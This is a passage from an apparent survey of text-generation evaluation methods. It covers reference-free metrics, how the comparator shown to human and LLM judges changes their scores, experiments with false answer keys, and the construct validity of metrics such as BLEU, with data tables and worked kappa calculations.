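| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% | 61.6 |
| People (the targets) | 2.85 | 2.94 | | | 54.9 |

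GPT-3 ranked first when annotators didn't see the target and last when they did. BART and BRIO had been trained on targets from this dataset and had learned what its writers tend to include, whereas GPT-3 was given an instruction. The targets got the lowest scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should use such a dataset only for the task its targets define, such as writing a summary within a certain length.

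Which metrics look good also depends on the protocol. Liu and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is higher when two scores put more pairs of systems in the same order. ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from annotators who saw the target and −0.21 with scores from those who saw the article. For an automated form of fact matching, the correlations were −0.17 and 0.67, so a metric that uses targets won't necessarily agree with people who use them.

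### The case against metrics without targets

Human-written targets are expensive, and a system in use has none for the texts it is producing. Researchers have developed metrics that score an output using only its input, without a target. Translation researchers call this *quality estimation*. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that researchers should not use these metrics to measure progress.

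Their argument starts from what a text generator does. It assigns a score to each possible output $y$ for an input $x$, then searches for an output with a high score. A metric $M$ without a target also assigns a score to $y$ given $x$, so it can serve as a generator in its own right:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y M(x, y)$$

A metric that needs no target can be used to generate text, so the best possible system according to that metric is the metric itself. Other systems can raise their scores only by producing outputs that the metric rates highly, whether or not these are better. A metric that needs a target can't be used this way, because the target isn't available when the text is generated.

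Deutsch and colleagues tested three metrics that don't use a human-written target. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, COMET-QE is trained to predict human ratings of translations, and QuestEval scores summaries by generating and answering questions. The researchers searched for outputs that scored highly on these metrics and compared them with the outputs of existing systems. For German to English, using COMET-QE to choose among one system's candidate translations gave a COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competing system. But the optimised outputs were often average or worse according to metrics that do use targets.

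One of the German sentences says that a man isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. "Kater" also means tomcat. Prism-src scored the human translation −1.6 and gave a better score, −0.4, to a translation that reads "he has only one powerful cat".

In another experiment, Deutsch and colleagues used the outputs they had found by optimising each metric as targets. Systems' scores for similarity to these targets had an average correlation of 0.95 with their Prism-src scores, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. Using one of these metrics is therefore roughly equivalent to comparing every system's output with the one found by optimising that metric. A better translation would lose marks for differing from that output.

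Human-written texts scored poorly too. Only one German-to-English system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations, and nearly all the summarisation systems scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval. The effect was weaker for COMET-QE, perhaps because it was trained on data that included ratings of human translations.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend spending money on human-written targets and using metrics that need no target only to diagnose how systems behave. They make an exception for qualities such as fluency and faithfulness, for which a target has no obvious use, but warn that optimising scores for these qualities would have the same effect.

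### How far the argument goes

The equivalence between a metric and a generator applies to any evaluator who sees only the source and the translation, including a bilingual expert. If the expert never made a mistake, the translation she rated highest would be the best one, and a system that learned to satisfy her would be excellent. The equivalence therefore does harm only through the metric's mistakes, which a search for high scores is likely to find. The amount of harm depends on how many mistakes there are and how hard developers search.

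A related weakness of the experiments is that Deutsch and colleagues couldn't afford to have people rate the optimised outputs, so they measured quality by likeness to human targets. They thought it very likely that human text was better than machine text, but this is doubtful for the news summaries. Both datasets they used come from the same CNN and *Daily Mail* collection in which Liu and colleagues' annotators rated the human summaries last. QuestEval's lower scores for the human summaries may therefore be at least partly correct.

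Deutsch and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no evidence that Prism-src's preference for outputs like its own had distorted its ranking of systems. They reply that the bias can exist without having affected the rankings in that study. This seems fair, but a bias that doesn't change the rankings matters less to someone who only wants to know which system is better.

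Human translations are no longer a reliable standard of quality either. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the annual competitions at WMT, the main conference on machine translation, where specialists mark errors in both human and machine translations. The human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. Depending on the pair, specialists found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages. But in 2025, the human translation was alone in first place for five language pairs, including English to Icelandic and English to Estonian.

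Kim and colleagues also damaged targets deliberately and checked whether metrics gave the same translation a higher score with the damaged target than with the original. When they replaced the target with a translation into the wrong language, the score was never higher with chrF, which compares character sequences, but it was higher for 12% and 14% of passages with two leading trained metrics. Their main finding is that metrics fail to detect changed names, with chrF scores higher for the damaged target 98% of the time. Changing a few names in a target should slightly reduce its overlap with a translation, but the average chrF score rose by 43 points on a 100-point scale, so those targets probably differed from the originals in some other way.

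### Translation metrics with and without targets

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent comparison. It compared metrics with human ratings in two ways for 14 language pairs that had human-written targets. The system score measures how well a metric reproduces people's ranking of whole systems, and the passage score measures how well it orders different translations of the same passage. A control metric that ignored the translation got a baseline system score of 0.51.

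| Metric | Uses target? | System score | Passage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (prompts OpenAI's o3) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 (trained on human ratings) | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |

The target helped both TASER and MetricX-25. TASER improved slightly at ranking systems and more at ranking translations of one passage. GPT-4.1, with no target and no special training, was as good as any other metric at ranking systems but worse than simple character matching at judging single passages. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the old metrics did. They suggest that the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages may have contributed, but say the result needs more analysis.

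Poor targets did the most harm to metrics that rely heavily on them. Lavie and colleagues compared the five language pairs on which the human translation ranked first with three on which it ranked around the middle (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German). BLEU's system score was 0.15 lower on the second group, while several judges that used no target scored 0.11 to 0.20 higher. Some of that rise may be due to the languages themselves, since models have plenty of training data for the second group.

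The competition also supports the warning about optimisation, but not the idea that targets prevent it. Some translation systems had probably been tuned to score well on particular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues removed these systems, the system score of MetricX-25 without targets rose from 0.681 to 0.747. The system score of COMET-22, which uses targets, rose almost as much, from 0.709 to 0.770. The scores of GPT-4.1 and chrF hardly changed, presumably because few developers had tuned their systems to these metrics. A developer can't see the test set's targets, but she can train a system on other texts to score well on a metric, and much of what it learns will carry over to the test set.

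*Pterodactyl* (Garland, 2026) describes judges that work without a target as increasingly common at WMT, though often complex and costly to run. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could rank translation systems better than traditional trained metrics.

### Targets written by machines

Human-written targets are also becoming rarer. The WMT (2026) competition made targets optional for metrics and produced them by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically.

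Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) made such targets for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human-written ones. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, with up to five kinds of prompt each. Three metrics that need no target scored every candidate translation, and a program picked one per document. The test therefore included artificial targets like those Deutsch and colleagues had used to expose a weakness.

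An early version of the program, which combined the rankings of two of the metrics, chose about 145 documents in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 weren't, and 51 of those were in Russian. The metrics had scored fluent Russian higher than correct Kazakh. Choosing the candidate most similar to the other leading candidates didn't solve the problem, because several models had made the same mistake, but adding a penalty for the wrong language did.

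People later rated the finished targets. The targets were about as good as the best competing systems' translations where the program had kept a translation by one of the strongest models, and up to 17 points worse on a 100-point scale where it hadn't. Where the targets were worse, a metric that rewards likeness to them would penalise the better systems for their improvements.

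## What the evaluator is asked, is shown and already knows

A passage, an encyclopedia or a target output affects a judgement only if the evaluator uses it. Evaluators may use the passage even when a researcher asks about the text alone, and they may rely on what they already know when asked to compare the text with the passage.

Suppose a rater sees the Eiffel passage and output A, "It opened in 1899", and has to say whether the sentence is good English. The question concerns only the output, but the passage supports the sentence, and her own knowledge that the tower opened in 1889 contradicts it. The English, the passage and her knowledge could each influence her score, and the researcher couldn't separate their effects from that single number.

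### A question that ignores what is on the screen

Belz and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind in their 2025 taxonomy. Crowd workers saw a short list of facts, such as a restaurant's name, area and price range, next to two sentences that different systems had written from it. They scored each sentence from 1 to 6 for "naturalness", guided by the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Because the question mentions neither the facts nor the other sentence, Belz and colleagues class the criterion as output-only and rename it native speaker likeness. They acknowledge in a footnote that the other material shown may have affected the results.

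They date the study to 2018, but the details match an earlier paper by the same group, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017). The workers in that paper also scored whether each sentence gave all the useful information in the list, so they needed to study the facts anyway. Their scores for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality were all highly correlated. Naturalness and quality had the highest correlation, 0.81, which is less surprising because both questions were about the language.

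The group then tried to separate the three criteria in *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), which collected ratings for 100 outputs from each of three systems under two set-ups. In the first, workers saw the facts and answered all three questions together. In the second, different tasks covered different questions, and workers who judged naturalness didn't see the facts. The table gives the Spearman correlations for a six-point scale and for an open-ended scale on which workers scored competing outputs relative to each other.

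| | Six-point: together | Six-point: separate | Relative: together | Relative: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The link between naturalness and quality disappeared, but the experiment changed two things at once, and splitting up the questions may account for some of the drop. In the first set-up, workers using the six-point scale hardly agreed with each other about either naturalness or quality, so much of the 0.54 correlation probably came from individual workers giving similar marks to both questions.

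But splitting the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because it made informativeness and quality *more* correlated. Novikova and colleagues suggest that this happened because workers saw the facts when judging either one. By this time their question about quality mentioned grammar, fluency and adequacy, so workers could have based their answers on any of these, and with the facts visible they seem to have relied mostly on adequacy. A cleaner test would have included a third set-up, with separate tasks but the facts still visible to those judging naturalness.

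*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that the organisers of the E2E challenge, a competition for systems that write restaurant descriptions, adopted the second set-up to keep the two sets of ratings apart. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports that one system clearly won on naturalness and another on quality.

Hiding the input helps only if the criterion can be judged without it. Nema and Khapra also hid the source when they collected ratings of answerability, but the standard definition of answerability requires the source.

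### Should the question decide the frame?

The rule that Belz and colleagues follow is practical because a reader can apply it to a published paper without new data, as long as the paper gives the question. It also lets us say that raters made a mistake. If the facts influenced workers who had to judge only the English, they did the task badly, but the task was still about the English.

If we instead classified an evaluation by whatever actually affects the scores, we would include too much, at least if we took that rule literally. For example, raters get tired, and a good sentence may look worse next to an excellent one. We also couldn't know which criterion an evaluation assessed until someone had run it, and two raters in the same study might have assessed different ones.

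But the question-based rule can defeat the taxonomy's purpose. Belz and colleagues want to group evaluations so that two good ones with the same criterion, systems and data can usually be expected to favour the same system. If showing the input changes which system wins, a study that shows it and a study that hides it will favour different systems, even though their questions are identical.

The two approaches are easier to reconcile if we treat them as answers to different questions. The wording put to evaluators is the best evidence of the *intended* frame. A researcher can find the *actual* frame by keeping the output and the question the same, changing one possible comparator, and seeing whether the scores change. For output A, she could show half the raters the original passage and the other half a version that says 1889. If the second group rates the English lower, the passage is part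 of the actual frame. Tiredness also affects scores, but it isn't part of the frame because raters don't compare the text with it.

People may not use a text they are shown. In the RoSE study, annotators who saw the source article ranked the systems in almost the same order as annotators who didn't.

### Human raters with different translations

Translation researchers often have people compare a machine translation with a human one instead of with the original, so that the raters don't need to be bilingual. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of human translation affects the scores. They used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, and each sentence also had four professional human translations. Twenty English speakers, in four groups of five, rated how much of the human translation's meaning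 the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Each group saw a different human translation. Five bilingual people compared the same machine translations with the Chinese originals.

Agreement between raters was low in every condition. The average kappa was 0.197 for pairs who saw the same human translation, 0.163 for pairs who saw different ones, and 0.190 for pairs who used the Chinese original. The groups rated identical outputs, but their average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the human translation strongly biases raters, and recommended using the original text.

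Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They found that several calculation errors had made the margins of error too narrow. With correct margins, the gap between 0.197 and 0.163 could easily be due to chance. They also ran a new experiment with crowd workers and found no significant evidence of bias.

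Ma and colleagues' argument about the average scores is weaker. The group averages span 0.76 points, and they point out that five individuals with the *same* human translation could differ by as much as 0.97. But an average over five people should vary much less than one person's score. The spans within the four groups were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97. If raters differ by about that much, chance alone should separate the highest and lowest of four group averages by only about 0.3. A gap of 0.76 would occur by chance in perhaps one or two cases in a hundred, if the assignment of people to groups was effectively random.

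So the human translation probably affected how generous the scores were, but we can't tell from the study whether it would favour one translation system over another, which is what matters in a competition. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences whose machine translation was much closer in wording to some human translations than to others.

"Bias" may also not be the right word. Raters were asked how well a machine translation agreed with a human translation, while the researchers wanted to know how well it agreed with the Chinese. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 when the human version was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, not everything is up to you to decide." The second version leaves open that some things *are* up to you, so a careful rater should give a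 lower score. Part of the difference in scores therefore comes from raters answering the question they were given.

### LLM judges that overrule the answer key

LLM judges make it easier to change one comparator at a time. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) varied the answer key that judges receive when they grade responses to short factual questions. Each question had two keys, the original and a false replacement, and two responses, one matching each key. For example, the question might be who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, with Shere Khan as the original key and Bing Russell, an actor, as the replacement. Given the false key, a judge that follows its instructions should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

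Three datasets supplied 1,000 questions each, and a fourth supplied 452. In a *random* swap, the false key was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as another person's name. In a *plausible* swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers kept only false keys that conflicted with the judge's knowledge, and checked the swaps and responses by hand.

False keys made all 13 judges less accurate on most of the tests, but by very different amounts. The table shows four of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps. The last two columns give the percentage of responses that the judge accepted under the false key.

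| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, false key | Accepted: matches the false key | Accepted: matches the original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

A judge that used only the key would have 100% and 0% in the last two columns, and one that used only its knowledge of the facts would have roughly the reverse. GPT-5 is close to the first pattern, but no other model is especially close to the second. GPT-4o rejected most responses of both kinds, as if a response had to match the key *and* be true. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most of both, as if either was enough. Llama-3.3-70B accepted the original answer more often than the other one, but still often rejected it.

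When the original key is also true, all these ways of judging give the same verdicts, because a response matches either both the key and the facts or neither. This is why all four judges look excellent in the first column, and why a high score on an ordinary test can't show which frame a judge is using.

### How much the judge's own answer matters

To test whether the judge's own knowledge caused the problem, Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions itself. Where its answer differed from the original key, they made the judge's answer the new key. The gap in accuracy between the original and new keys was then close to zero. The judges could therefore grade against a changed key, which suggests that they failed in the other tests because the key conflicted with their own answers.

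This explanation is incomplete, however. On these questions the *original* key conflicted with the judge's answer, so if any disagreement were enough to cause errors, accuracy should have been lower with the original key than with the new one. The judge was probably less confident on questions where it disagreed with the dataset, and some disagreements were slight. In one, the key for a word meaning the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism". The judge's confidence in its own answer and how absurd the key is probably matter more than disagreement alone.

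These are also the questions the judge would have got wrong in an ordinary test. Judges could apparently grade many of them with an answer key, so a judge that has an approved answer doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

Other results from the same study fit this explanation. Plausible swaps did less harm than random ones. On SciQ, for example, they reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 22.0 points, compared with 48.7 for random swaps. When the false key was a person's name, famous people caused more errors than obscure ones. A judge's training data can provide good evidence that Dwayne Johnson didn't play the Elephant Man, but much less evidence about someone who rarely or never appears in it. Judges also followed the key more often when the answer was likely to change over time, which is reassuring because the key to such a question may be newer than the judge's training data.

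### Attempts to make judges follow the key

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with a false key on SciQ and on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
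| Explicit instruction to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote over several such verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction helped in every test but did not fix most of the problem. Written reasoning nearly eliminated the loss for plausible swaps on PopQA but greatly increased it for random swaps on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them GPT-4o had rejected the key based on its prior knowledge. For the question about Mowgli, it wrote that the key was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

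The choice of judge mattered far more than any of these prompts. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, since the larger model did worse in some families. On one dataset, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model lost 30.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 23.7. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict requires setting their own beliefs aside, but they haven't tested this.

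Sun and colleagues, whose experiments with conflicting passages appeared earlier, came across the same problem in a more natural setting. They had GPT-4o judge whether free-text answers matched approved ones, and compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 50 examples. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person, and 0.90 between two people. The sample is small, so if about half the answers were correct, this difference amounts to roughly three verdicts.

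One disagreement involved a passage that recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether you can treat a toothache without seeing a dentist, and the approved answer was "Yes". The model under test repeated the passage's claim that you can, along with most of its advice. GPT-4o marked this wrong because the advice was dangerous. We would want a medical assistant to object in the same way, but GPT-4o was judging whether the answer matched the approved one, so its verdict was wrong.

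Sun and colleagues warn that newer models may make worse judges, because GPT-5.2 had consistent beliefs about more of the questions than the other models did, and because conflicting passages reduced its accuracy the most when it had to ignore them and answer from memory. But in the second result, GPT-5.2 gave too much weight to the text it was given, whereas GPT-4o, as a judge, gave too little weight to the approved answer. Sun and colleagues also didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's results with false keys are evidence against their warning.

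### Judges that mix up criteria

A judge can also make the wrong comparison when it isn't using its knowledge of the world. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of a summary correlated more strongly with each other than human scores did. To find out why, they took 1,000 good texts, damaged each in 18 ways, and had judges score the results on 11 criteria. Each kind of damage was supposed to affect only some criteria, and 40 human annotators checked a sample to confirm which ones.

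One text summarised a conversation in which Brian says that other brands of tablet are better than Apple. The damaged version has him say that Apple is the best, which makes the summary unfaithful but leaves the English just as good. Damage of this kind lowered GPT-3.5's scores for absence of contradictions by an average of 3.68 points on a five-point scale, and its scores for fluency by 2.80. Spelling mistakes lowered the fluency scores only slightly more, by 3.27.

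GPT-3.5 could identify what Brian really said only by comparing the summary with the conversation, so its fluency scores depended on the input. The effect was specific to contradictions, as adding invented details, such as Brian's experience as a reviewer, lowered fluency by only 0.27. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should have fallen, but worse at keeping the others unchanged.

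More detailed definitions of the criteria had little effect on GPT-3.5, and an explicit instruction to consider only the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Hu and colleagues also tried having the judge list errors before scoring, check its own evaluation, or read the definitions of the other criteria, but none of these helped much in general. Novikova and colleagues used a simpler remedy, which was to withhold the source from people rating fluency, since they don't need it. Without the source, the judge couldn't have penalised the change to Brian's opinion.

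These judges are now old, and newer ones seem to respond more to the wording of the question. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, changing the definition of a hallucination changed about half of GPT-5.4's verdicts on one model's answers. But that experiment tested whether verdicts change when they should. A judge can improve at this without getting better at keeping its scores the same when they shouldn't change, which Hu and colleagues found was harder for GPT-4.

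### When a judge's own knowledge is useful

A judge needs some knowledge of the world to work at all. If the answer key says "Paris" and the response is "the French capital", the judge has to know that these are the same place to mark the response correct. Researchers can't remove this knowledge, so they have to control what the judge uses it for.

A judge can legitimately use its own knowledge to assess whether a text is factually true. Sometimes that knowledge is the only evidence available, though it may be incomplete or out of date. A judge that is unsure what year a bridge opened should look it up, and one without a search tool should be able to say that it can't tell.

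When the frame of reference is a specific text, judging answers by outside knowledge distorts the measurement. In FaithEval, for example, a judge that marked factually false answers wrong would penalise models that follow the passage and might reward those that ignore it.

Keys can also be wrong, and it helps if the judge points this out. If a key gives 1899 instead of 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the judge rejects the response "1899" without explanation, the researcher can't tell whether the response failed to match the key or the key was false. It would be more useful to ask the judge for two separate outputs, a verdict according to the key and a note of any doubts about it, so that a person can check the doubtful keys.

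When there is no key or target, the judge's own preferences have more influence. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested 20 metrics that score a summary by how probable it is under a language model, using summaries of 500 documents from each of two news datasets. The metrics tended to favour summaries by their own underlying model, and did so more when they compared the summary with the article instead of a human-written summary. Some also preferred longer summaries, which complicates the comparison. Current judges usually write a verdict instead of calculating a probability, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

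A judge may also have learned the same factual error as the system it grades. If both have learned that the tower opened in 1899, a judge with no key will accept that date, and it may still accept it when the key gives 1889. To check for this, a researcher can add questions she knows the judge gets wrong and include responses that repeat its error. She can also supply false keys for a few questions the judge gets right, to test whether it follows the key over its own correct answer.

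## What the choice of frame does to the validity of a metric

Researchers usually validate a metric by comparing its scores with human ones. This comparison can mislead them if the metric and the people use different frames of reference. A metric that checks summaries against their articles will sometimes disagree with people who check them against the facts, even when both are right.

### Construct validity

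We can't measure a language model's abilities directly, as we can a person's height. We can only infer them from other measurements. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a *construct*, a term from the social sciences. Faithfulness and fluency are constructs too. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal assessments of construct validity began in psychological testing, where researchers wanted to test for things they couldn't verify directly, such as personality.

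*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes two checks. For *convergent validity*, a measure should correlate with other measures of the same construct, and for *discriminant validity*, it should not correlate with measures of unrelated constructs. Suppose a faithfulness metric has a correlation of 0.5 with human scores for faithfulness and 0.6 with human scores for fluency. Its discriminant validity is poor, because it tracks fluency more closely than the faithfulness it is meant to measure.

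Few qualities of a text are completely unrelated, since a system that writes well may also read its input well. Campbell and Fiske (1959) offer a more practical check, which *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) applies to questionnaires. A researcher measures several constructs, each with several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Different measures of the same construct should correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs.

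*An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) describes an earlier study of systems that write descriptions to help a reader pick out an object. The automatic metrics tended to correlate with each other, and so did the measures of readers' performance, such as how quickly they found the object and how many mistakes they made. But no metric correlated significantly with the measures of performance. The metrics seem to have measured something in common, but not what helped readers. Some of them, including BLEU and ROUGE, compared the descriptions with human-written ones, so their agreement could reflect that shared frame of reference.

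### The argument from frames

The case against validating a metric across frames goes like this:

1. Researchers accept a metric as a measure of a criterion because its scores agree with human judgements.
2. This agreement is evidence for the metric only if the human judgements assess the same criterion.
3. Judgements that use different frames of reference assess different criteria.
4. **So:** agreement with human judgements made in another frame doesn't, by itself, show that a metric measures its criterion.

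Premise 1 describes normal practice. Belz and colleagues call correlation with human assessments the standard way of validating a new metric.

Premise 3 is true if "frame" means what the evaluator compared the text with. It is less convincing if "frame" means a label in a taxonomy, because some labels are a matter of convention, such as the one given to the earlier turns of a conversation. The reverse of premise 3 is false, since grammaticality and fluency are different criteria even though both concern the output alone. Matching the frames is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

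Premise 2 is the one to question, because a metric can be useful without measuring what we care about. We return to this objection after showing how badly a comparison across frames can go wrong.

### A perfect metric with a kappa of 0.06

Suppose we run an error-free faithfulness metric on two sets of 100 outputs and compare its verdicts with error-free human judgements of truth.

| | First set | Second set |
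|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | 80 | 50 |
| Faithful but false | 0 | 25 |
| Unfaithful but true | 5 | 15 |
| Unfaithful and false | 15 | 10 |
| **Kappa between metric and truth** | **0.83** | **0.06** |

In the first set, the metric passes 80 of the 100 outputs, the people pass 85, and they agree on 95. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so kappa is 0.24/0.29, or 0.83, which most researchers would consider very good.

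In the second set, the metric passes 75 outputs and the people pass 65, and their verdicts agree on 60. Chance agreement is 0.575, so kappa is 0.025/0.425, or 0.06. The same metric now looks worthless, although it is still perfect.

If we call the four counts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, from top to bottom, kappa simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

Kappa is zero when $ad = bc$, that is, when faithful outputs are true exactly as often as unfaithful ones. The second set comes close, with 67% of the faithful outputs true and 60% of the unfaithful ones. In the first set, the figures are 100% and 25%. Kappa here measures how faithfulness and truth are related in a particular set of outputs, not how well the metric detects faithfulness.

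Suppose a researcher wants a faithfulness metric but has only labels for truth, and she is choosing between our perfect metric and a program that looks everything up in a flawless encyclopedia. The program gets a kappa of 1 on both sets, so she adopts it as her faithfulness metric even though it never looks at the input. If she used only the first set, she would have little reason to suspect a problem, because both candidates do well there. Swings this large are realistic, judging by how much GPT-5.4's agreement with human labels changed when Valjakka and colleagues gave the model a different definition of a hallucination.

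### When a proxy is good enough

The objection to premise 2 is that we often measure one thing to predict another. If a company's manuals are reliable, checking answers against them may be an easy way to find false answers. In the first set, every faithful output is true, so a company that published only the faithful outputs would publish no falsehoods. It would lose five true answers, which may be acceptable.

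A correlation across frames is evidence that the metric predicted the human judgements for those outputs, but it may not do so for others. Our sets differ in two ways, neither of which involves the metric. In the second set, 25 outputs repeat errors from their inputs, which might happen if the company began to take its material from the open web. The unfaithful outputs in that set are also true more often, which might happen if the company switched to a model that knows more, so an improvement to the system can make a proxy stop working.

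The same thing can happen when researchers rank systems. If our two sets come from two systems, the metric ranks them correctly, since the first is both more faithful (80 outputs against 75) and more truthful (85 against 65). Suppose a third system produces 60 outputs that are faithful and true, 35 that are unfaithful but true, and 5 that are unfaithful and false. It is the most truthful, with 95 true outputs, but the metric ranks it last because only 60 are faithful.

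Correlations don't carry over from one criterion to another as well as we might expect. If a metric $m$ has a correlation of $r_{mf}$ with faithfulness, and faithfulness has a correlation of $r_{ft}$ with truth, the metric's correlation with truth can be anywhere in the range

$$r_{mf}\, r_{ft} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{mf}^2)(1 - r_{ft}^2)}$$

If both known correlations are 0.7, the metric's correlation with truth could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so the metric might not measure truth at all. If they are 0.8 and 0.95, the range is from 0.57 to 0.95, and the metric must be at least moderately useful. A proxy can therefore be justified, but only with evidence of how the two criteria are related in outputs like the ones we intend to evaluate.

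A 2003 machine translation study by Akiba and colleagues found that BLEU correlated strongly with human judgements only when the systems were of a similar type, according to the online bibliography *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*. Optimising a system for a metric can also make that metric a poor proxy for quality, as Deutsch and colleagues argued about metrics that need no reference text.

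### BLEU's mixed record

BLEU correlates far better with some human evaluations than with others. Belz and colleagues ask why anyone would expect one metric to correlate equally well with criteria as different as fluency and accuracy of content. If BLEU measures similarity to a target, while people judge fluency from the output alone and accuracy from the input or the facts, we should expect mixed results.

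This doesn't show that BLEU is valid, since a metric that measured nothing well would also have a mixed record. But we can't tell these explanations apart by averaging over all the studies, and should first group the studies by what the human evaluators compared the text with. One clue is that BLEU's developers, as Reiter and Belz note, found that its scores correlated better with the judgments of people who spoke only one of the two languages than with those of bilingual people, who could compare the translation with the original.

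Belz and colleagues also cite a 2006 study of weather forecasts as finding high correlations between metrics and fluency but none with accuracy. That study, Belz and Reiter's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, doesn't seem to support the contrast. It collected a single score for readability, clarity and general appropriateness, and all five of its systems received the content they had to express. The contrast fits the 2009 paper by Reiter and Belz better. They concluded that metrics may be useful for measuring the quality of the language in weather forecasts but not the quality of the content, though the evidence for language was weaker than they would have liked.

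In the 2006 study, nine people experienced in reading forecasts for offshore oil rigs scored the systems' descriptions of the wind, and BLEU's correlation with their scores was 0.79. However, they rated a system with hand-written rules highest, whereas every metric gave a higher score to a statistical system that chose the most common phrasing. For midnight, human forecasters often wrote "by late evening" or "later", and the rule-based system wrote "by midnight". Its developers had avoided some common phrases that they thought were bad for readers, and the metrics gave it lower scores because its wording differed from the human forecasters'.

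Reiter and Belz later argued more generally that comparing a text with human-written ones measures how closely the text matches what writers do, while most human evaluations measure its effect on readers.

The correlation of 0.79 also depends heavily on one very poor system, which chose its phrasing at random. Without that system, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is about 0.60. With so few systems, a metric can look good mainly because it gives the worst one a low score, which almost any metric could do in any frame.

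In *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020) found that BLEU and similar metrics did not become less popular after several studies reported that they correlated poorly with human judgements. Researchers even adopted BLEU for new tasks such as question generation, although it was not designed to check whether a question is answerable.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

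Correlations can also be too high. Belz and colleagues report near-perfect correlations between criteria such as readability and similarity of meaning, which look like a failure of discriminant validity. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* treats high correlations between supposedly distinct constructs as a sign that the measures are contaminated.

The two sets of human scores could also correlate without contamination, if the clearest systems really did preserve the most meaning. Both sets would then be valid, but the systems would be a poor test for a metric. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.95, the formula above implies that any metric with a correlation of 0.8 with one must have a correlation of at least 0.57 with the other.

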